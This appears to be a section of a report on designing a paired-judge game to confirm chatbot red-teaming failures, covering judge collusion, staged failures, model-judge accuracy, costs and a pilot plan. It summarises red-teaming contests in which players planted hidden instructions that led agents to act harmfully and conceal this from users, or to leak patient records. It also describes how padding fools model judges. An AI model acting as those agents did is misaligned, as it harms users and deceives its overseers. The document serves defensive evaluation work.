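Partisans matter most if the organiser publishes a comparison between companies. Suppose two models are equally safe, each with 500 failures in 10,000 responses, and 10% of judges are partisans. The table shows the results for one model, assuming staff make no mistakes when checking matches.

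| Judges | Matches on "failure" | Real failures after staff checks |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 415 | 320 |
| 10% always flag this model | 679 | 336 |
| 10% always clear this model | 336 | 259 |

Without staff checks, attacking a rival is far more effective than protecting a favourite, because there are 19 acceptable responses that trolls can mark as failures for every real failure they can hide. Staff checks almost eliminate the effect of attacks but do not reduce the effect of protection, which still makes the favoured model look 19% safer than it is. The organiser needs the second round for split responses here too.

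Hiding the models' names would stop casual partisans but not determined ones, since *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that simple software could usually recognise which model wrote a response. Including test items from every model helps expose partisans who lie, because they will be much less accurate about one company's model than about the others.

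Partisans can also distort a comparison as authors. If a hundred fans of one company spent all their time attacking a rival's model, they would find more failures there. The server should therefore assign models to authors at random, and the organiser should compare failures per attempt instead of total failures.

### Checking for staged failures

Matching does not protect against staged failures, because both judges see the same misleading text and can honestly agree about it. Judges may even agree more often on staged failures than on real ones, since whoever stages a failure can make it as blatant as they like.

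The organiser's server should run every conversation itself and store all of it, because an author who could submit screenshots could fake a chatbot's response. People have faked evidence in other contests even when it was much harder to do. In 2009, DARPA asked teams to find ten balloons across the United States. The winning team had to filter out many false reports, including fabricated pictures of people disguised as DARPA officials, according to *Crowdsourcing Dilemma*.

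**Judges should see the whole conversation.** The invented address looks like a leak only if judges can't see the message where the author supplied it. Similarly, an author might tell a chatbot to answer "yes" to everything, ask whether bleach is safe to drink, and submit only the last exchange. Judges need every earlier message, any uploaded file and any standing instructions the author could change. Long conversations give an author more places to hide a trick, so the organiser could limit their length. The server could also highlight words in the response that first appeared in the author's messages.

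The server should rerun the stored conversation in a new session, without the author's saved settings or earlier chats. If the failure disappears, something outside the conversation may have caused it, but the cause could also be chance, because responses vary. Suppose a chatbot gives out an address once in 100 attempts. An author who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of seeing this, but ten reruns have only a 10% chance of reproducing it. A leak that rare is still serious for a shop with a million customers. The server's record of the author's attempts will help staff estimate how common the failure is.

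Rerunning a prompt that dictates the response won't expose it, because the result will be the same every time. The server can instead change a detail that the prompt's author supplied. For example, if it replaces an invented address with a different invented one and the chatbot repeats the new address, the chatbot was copying from the conversation rather than leaking anything.

**The rules should state in advance what doesn't count.** In LMSYS's game Bad Words, the goal is to get the model to say a particular word. LMSYS says that models that are easy to persuade are not worse, just more controllable. Inie and colleagues mention a similar competition, HackAPrompt, in which the goal was almost always to make the model produce one fixed sentence. Players who come from such games may submit text they told the model to say, without meaning to deceive anyone.

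For most rules, the organiser could ask whether the model added anything harmful that the author had not supplied. Repeating, translating or summarising the author's insult would not count. A role-play that led the model to give real instructions for making a weapon would count, even though the author invented the characters, because the instructions came from the model. Some developers may want stricter rules, such as a ban on certain slurs even in quotations, and these need to be on the published list too.

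Judges could have a separate answer, "dictated", for responses that the author dictated. It should score the same as "no failure", so that nobody gains points by choosing one over the other. A saboteur could use "dictated" to dismiss real failures, so if one judge answers "failure" and the other answers "dictated", the server should rerun the conversation with the author's details changed and then ask a new pair of judges.

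## Testing the game and comparing it with other checks

Public red-teaming contests already confirm thousands of failures without requiring players to agree. Some developers use these contests before releasing a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists a public bug bounty run by Gray Swan among its outside checks. An output-agreement game is worth building only if it confirms failures that existing checks miss, or confirms the same ones with less expert time. In theory it could save a lot of expert time, but only a pilot can show whether real judges are as accurate and independent as those in the running example.

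### How contests confirm failures now

A program can confirm a failure if the rule names a definite event, such as the model saying a target word in LMSYS's game Bad Words. Programs can also check an AI agent's actions, such as whether it sent an email to the wrong person. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which more than 500 people attacked agents in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks where an attacker plants instructions in the data an agent reads. The researchers still checked attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

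Other failures depend on what a response means, so Gray Swan uses model judges and lets players appeal to people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, which had 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and written criteria for success. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and players had to make it disclose another patient's records. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. Model judges gave instant verdicts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped calibrate the judges and reviewed all the appeals, according to Gray Swan (2025).

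*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest. Players hid instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, they had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final message to the user. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, a program compared the agent's actions with the target action, and a model judge scored the final message from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. The message had to score above 7 on every one. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the model judge.

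The 464 participants had 271,588 chats with 13 models and asked for a verdict on 67,634 of them. Only 8,648 of these submissions (13%) succeeded, although players had seen the agent's response before submitting it. With judges like those in the running example, plain matching starts to reward flagging failures at a base rate of about 14%, slightly above this success rate.

Duplicate attacks are hard to define. In the 2025 contest, a player could score only once for each combination of scenario and model, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. Five players tied for first place with 924 successes, which is exactly 44 × 21, so they had probably run out of combinations. Different players could still score with the same attack. In the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues removed repeated attacks on the same model and scenario only if the text was identical, so changing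 one character made an attack count as new. They later found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that had worked in 21 scenarios. An output-agreement game would have the same problem, because judges who match on a response don't know how many similar ones other pairs have confirmed.

Appeals correct wrongful rejections but not false successes, because a player credited with a false success has no reason to appeal. Under the rules of Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*, players can appeal if the model judge rejects a submission, and staff and invited experts review these cases after the contest closes. GSMA allows no appeals.

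The organisers had other ways of limiting errors. The rules of the 2025 contest excluded most staged failures by requiring the model to produce most of the harmful content itself. The organisers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter model judge before selecting 4,700 for a benchmark. Dziemian and colleagues based their pass mark of 7 on experience from earlier contests and did not tune it on their own data. They ran each attack only once during the contest. When they later reran 2,679 successful attacks, some no longer worked on the original model, although at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models.

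*Adversarial Nibbler* relied on 14 professional raters, who took just over five minutes per item, partly because they also answered questions about the prompt, the type of harm and the people affected. At that speed, rating all 1,518 submissions five times would take more than 630 hours, and rating the 67,634 submissions in Gray Swan's later contest just once would take more than 5,600 hours.

One in ten of the raters' items was a test item. On these, raters averaged 92% for image safety and 82% for prompt safety. One rater scored below 75% on prompts, but Quaye and colleagues reviewed that person's answers, concluded that the rater was careful and often unsure, and kept the ratings, which an automatic cut-off at 75% would have discarded.

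### Which failures suit which check

| Kind of failure | Most suitable check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden word, a leaked password or an unauthorised payment | Program | It either happened or it didn't |
| Instructions for a weapon or dangerous medical advice | Experts | Most people can't tell whether the details are right |
| Familiar harms in very large numbers | Model judge, with people checking a sample | It is quick and cheap |
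| Cruelty, manipulation or unwanted sexual remarks | Possibly matching | No program can test for them, but most people recognise them |
| Indirect insults that few outsiders notice | Members of the group concerned, with arbitration | Random pairs would usually clear them |

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot how to return a present bought for someone who has since died, and the chatbot makes a joke about it. A list of forbidden words wouldn't catch this, but people don't need special training to see what is wrong. Two strangers would probably match on a rule against mocking customers.

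But a model judge might recognise the cruelty too, and within seconds. The case for matching therefore depends on how often model judges get such responses wrong.

### How accurate model judges are

Results from recent tests of model judges vary widely. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a judge's labels with people's on 500 responses. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 responses that people considered unsafe, but it flagged 43 of the 314 they considered safe, apparently because the topic sounded dangerous. *ATTCK-R* (2026) estimates that its judge flagged about 12% of acceptable conversations and missed about 15% of failures.

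In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested judges on 596 responses that people had labelled. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful responses, and about 84% of its flags were correct. Three general chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65%. When Gao surrounded a harmful response with innocent-looking text and left the harmful part unchanged, these judges changed their verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. People may be harder to fool this way, and a pilot could check by showing them the same responses.

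High agreement can hide poor judgement. In *MultiBreak* (2026), people agreed with a classifier called Llama Guard on 77% to 93% of responses, depending on which model had written them. For one of those models, Cohen's kappa was only 0.12, barely better than chance.

The judges named in *ATTCK-R* and *MultiBreak* were small or are now old, so one of today's leading models would probably do better. The organiser should still test any model judge on a few hundred labelled responses from the model under attack and count its misses separately for each rule, because a judge that does well on weapons may still miss manipulation.

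### What 10,000 responses would cost

If two players judge each of the 10,000 responses in the running example, they make 20,000 judgements, which take 167 hours at 30 seconds each. Both players choose "failure" for 415 responses. These include 320 of the 500 actual failures, so the game misses 180.

The table compares the game with other methods. It assumes that an expert flags 95% of failures and 2% of acceptable responses, takes five minutes per response, as *Adversarial Nibbler*'s raters did, and makes mistakes independently of the players and the model judge.

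| Method | Player judgements | Expert hours | Failures confirmed (of 500) | False alarms confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reads everything | 0 | 833 | 475 | 190 |
| Pairs, then expert reads matches on "failure" | 20,000 | 35 | 304 | 2 |
| The same, with a new pair for each split | 23,740 | 45 | 401 | 2 |
| Model judge with *ATTCK-R*'s error rates, then expert reads its flags | 0 | 130 | 404 | 23 |
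| Model judge with *SARSteer*'s error rates, then expert reads its flags | 0 | 149 | 467 | 26 |
| Model judge with *ATTCK-R*'s error rates, then pairs, then expert | 3,130 | 24 | 258 | Fewer than 1 |

Having an expert review every response finds the most failures, but it is by far the slowest method. It also produces the most false alarms, because even a careful expert makes many mistakes when judging 9,500 acceptable responses. A second expert could remove nearly all of these false alarms by rereading the 665 flagged responses.

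The game does best when split responses go to a new pair. With this rule, the game leads to about as many confirmed failures as a model judge with *ATTCK-R*'s error rates and uses about a third of the expert time, but players must contribute 198 hours. With *SARSteer*'s error rates, the model judge leads to 66 more confirmed failures than the game and needs no players. An organiser with enough expert time should therefore choose a good model judge for harms that it recognises reliably.

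These figures overstate how well the game works if judges make the same mistakes. If every judge wrongly flags the same 475 acceptable responses, experts have to read 820 matches from the first round instead of 415, which takes 68 hours but is still manageable. It is worse if judges miss the same failures, because experts never see a failure that both judges consider acceptable.

Players could instead check only the responses that the model judge has cleared. With *ATTCK-R*'s error rates, that would be 8,435 responses, of which 75 are failures. Pairs of players would need to make 16,870 judgements, which would confirm 48 of the failures and wrongly flag 84 other responses. Because fewer than 1% of the responses would be failures, players paid only for matching their partner would also soon learn to answer "no failure" every time.

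The game is more useful if the model judge has a serious weakness. The worst chat model in Gao's test caught 6% of harmful responses. If a model judge did as badly on one kind of failure, it would miss 470 out of 500, and pairs of players would confirm about 300 of those. The organiser should therefore find out which rules the model judge handles badly and send players only the responses submitted under those rules.

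The full game needs more judgements than the table shows, because two players must also judge each of the 1,875 known failures planted for the 3-to-1 scoring rule. That brings the total to about 27,500 judgements, or 229 hours at 30 seconds each. If each judge stayed for 91 minutes, the average for the ESP Game, and used 20 judgements on the test items for newcomers, the organiser would need about 170 judges. Thirty seconds may be too low an estimate, particularly for long conversations. If players took as long as *Adversarial Nibbler*'s raters, the game would need ten times as many hours.

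### Running a pilot

The wording of the instructions may affect what authors find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, turned five real sets of instructions into 45 versions by varying the harm they named and how precisely they described it. They gave each version to the same attacking model, which produced 22,500 attacks on five target models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Short and long instructions both had higher success rates than medium-length ones.

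No people took part in these simulations, and the researchers suggest that definitions may have triggered refusals, which human authors would be less likely to produce. Examples and definitions also came with particular templates, so other features of those templates could explain some of the differences. Judges need definitions in any case, so the organiser could give authors the same ones, along with some examples of past failures. It should also publish the instructions with the results, because a low count of some kind of failure could be due to the instructions as much as to the model.

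A pilot with 10,000 responses could proceed as follows:

1. **Write the rules.** Choose one or two harms that most people can recognise but that the model judge often misses. Ask two experts to label 300 responses, and rewrite any rule that they interpret differently. Decide in advance which results would justify continuing.
2. **Seed known failures.** Mix confirmed failures into the queue, including subtle ones, and add some staged failures to see whether judges notice them. Use the same seeded items throughout the pilot, spread evenly over time, so that any change in the judges' answers is easy to detect.
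3. **Plant test colluders.** Let staff run about 10% of the judging accounts. Some should always answer "no failure", some should share a code or copy a chatbot, and some should protect one seeded jailbreak and judge everything else honestly. Tell players that test accounts exist and refund any points lost to them. The people looking for cheats should not know which accounts these are.
4. **Run two versions.** Assign judges at random to score for matching or to receive fixed points for each verdict. Divide the new responses at random between the two groups, but show both groups the same seeded failures. Run the model judge on everything.
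5. **Audit accepted and rejected responses.** Discard the test colluders' verdicts and replace them with honest ones. Then have experts read every match on "failure" and a random sample of the rest, without telling them what the judges or the model judge decided.
6. **Decide.** Compare the results with the targets from the first step.

The second version of the game, in which judges earn fixed points, matters because two independent verdicts are useful even if nobody is rewarded for agreeing, as in *STAR*. If these judges do just as well, the organiser should keep the pairs but drop the reward for matching, which encourages judges to guess what their partner will say.

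The audit has to include rejected responses, or the organiser can't tell how many failures the game missed. At the rates assumed so far, the two judges disagree on 1,870 responses and both clear 7,715. Experts could read all 415 responses that both judges labelled "failure", 300 of those they disagreed on and 1,000 of those they cleared, which would take 143 hours. The experts should find about 26 failures among the 300, and the organiser could then estimate that all 1,870 contain between about 100 and 220.

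The cleared responses are harder to audit, because the sample of 1,000 should contain only about 3 failures. An expert who wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses would add about 20 false alarms, so a second expert needs to check every flag. If the experts find no failures in the sample, the organiser can be 95% confident that the judges cleared no more than about 23 failures in total. Authors should also be able to appeal a few rejections each, since they may explain a failure that both judges overlooked.

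The organiser can check whether judges are drifting towards "no failure" by comparing how often they flag seeded failures at the beginning and end of the pilot. Average accuracy over the whole pilot could hide such a drift. To have a good chance of noticing a fall from 80% flagged to 70%, the organiser needs about 300 verdicts on seeded failures from each period, for each version of the game.

The organiser should keep matching only if pairs confirm real failures that the model judge missed, judges still flag the seeded failures at the end, and the test colluders are caught and block few failures. If pairs mostly confirm what the model judge already flagged, the organiser can keep the authors and leave the judging to software and experts.

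### Protecting players and keeping prompts private

Authors choose what to attack, but judges have to read whatever the server sends them. *Adversarial Nibbler*'s professional raters had support designed for people who work with harmful material, and its participants had written advice and an email address for help. Experienced researchers need protection too. Feffer and colleagues note that checking their own results exposed them to stories of murder, abuse and self-harm.

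Planting failures to keep judges honest further increases players' exposure. If two judges read each of the 500 real failures, players see a failure 1,000 times. The 1,875 planted failures add 3,750 views, making the total nearly five times as high. Planting mild failures would help only for rules where the real failures are also mild, since planted and real failures must look alike.

The organiser should therefore keep graphic violence, sexual abuse and detailed descriptions of self-harm out of the public game and send them to trained staff. For everything else, players should be able to exclude categories and leave any response immediately without losing points. They should also be adults, as Gray Swan requires. A leaderboard encourages people to keep going when they would rather stop, so the organiser could cap how many verdicts earn points each day.

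Confirmed prompts are dangerous because other people can use them, so contest organisers usually restrict access. Players in Gray Swan's 2025 contest had to keep their submissions private until 30 days after it ended. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on an open model but on none of the closed ones. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and the full set to government institutes in Britain and the United States. LMSYS planned to release its data after a short delay for disclosure.

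An output-agreement game leaks more than these contests because at least two strangers read each prompt. In the running example, a judge who gave about 160 verdicts would see roughly eight new prompts that had made the model fail. A confidentiality rule would deter honest players from sharing prompts but would do little to stop someone who joined the game just to collect them.

Judges still need enough of the prompt to recognise a staged failure. For prompts that could do real harm, staff or software could replace the part that gets past the safeguards with a short description, but keep the user's request and any facts the user supplied. Judges could then see that an author had invented the customer's address without learning how to extract a real one. Staff would compare the description with the full prompt before paying the author. Planted failures carry less risk if the developer has already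 fixed them, because their prompts should no longer work.

Waiting for one developer to fix a problem may not be enough, because the same attack may work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues found that 44 attacks on the most resistant model in their contest also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. The organiser should therefore test a confirmed prompt on other companies' models and warn the affected developers before anyone publishes it.
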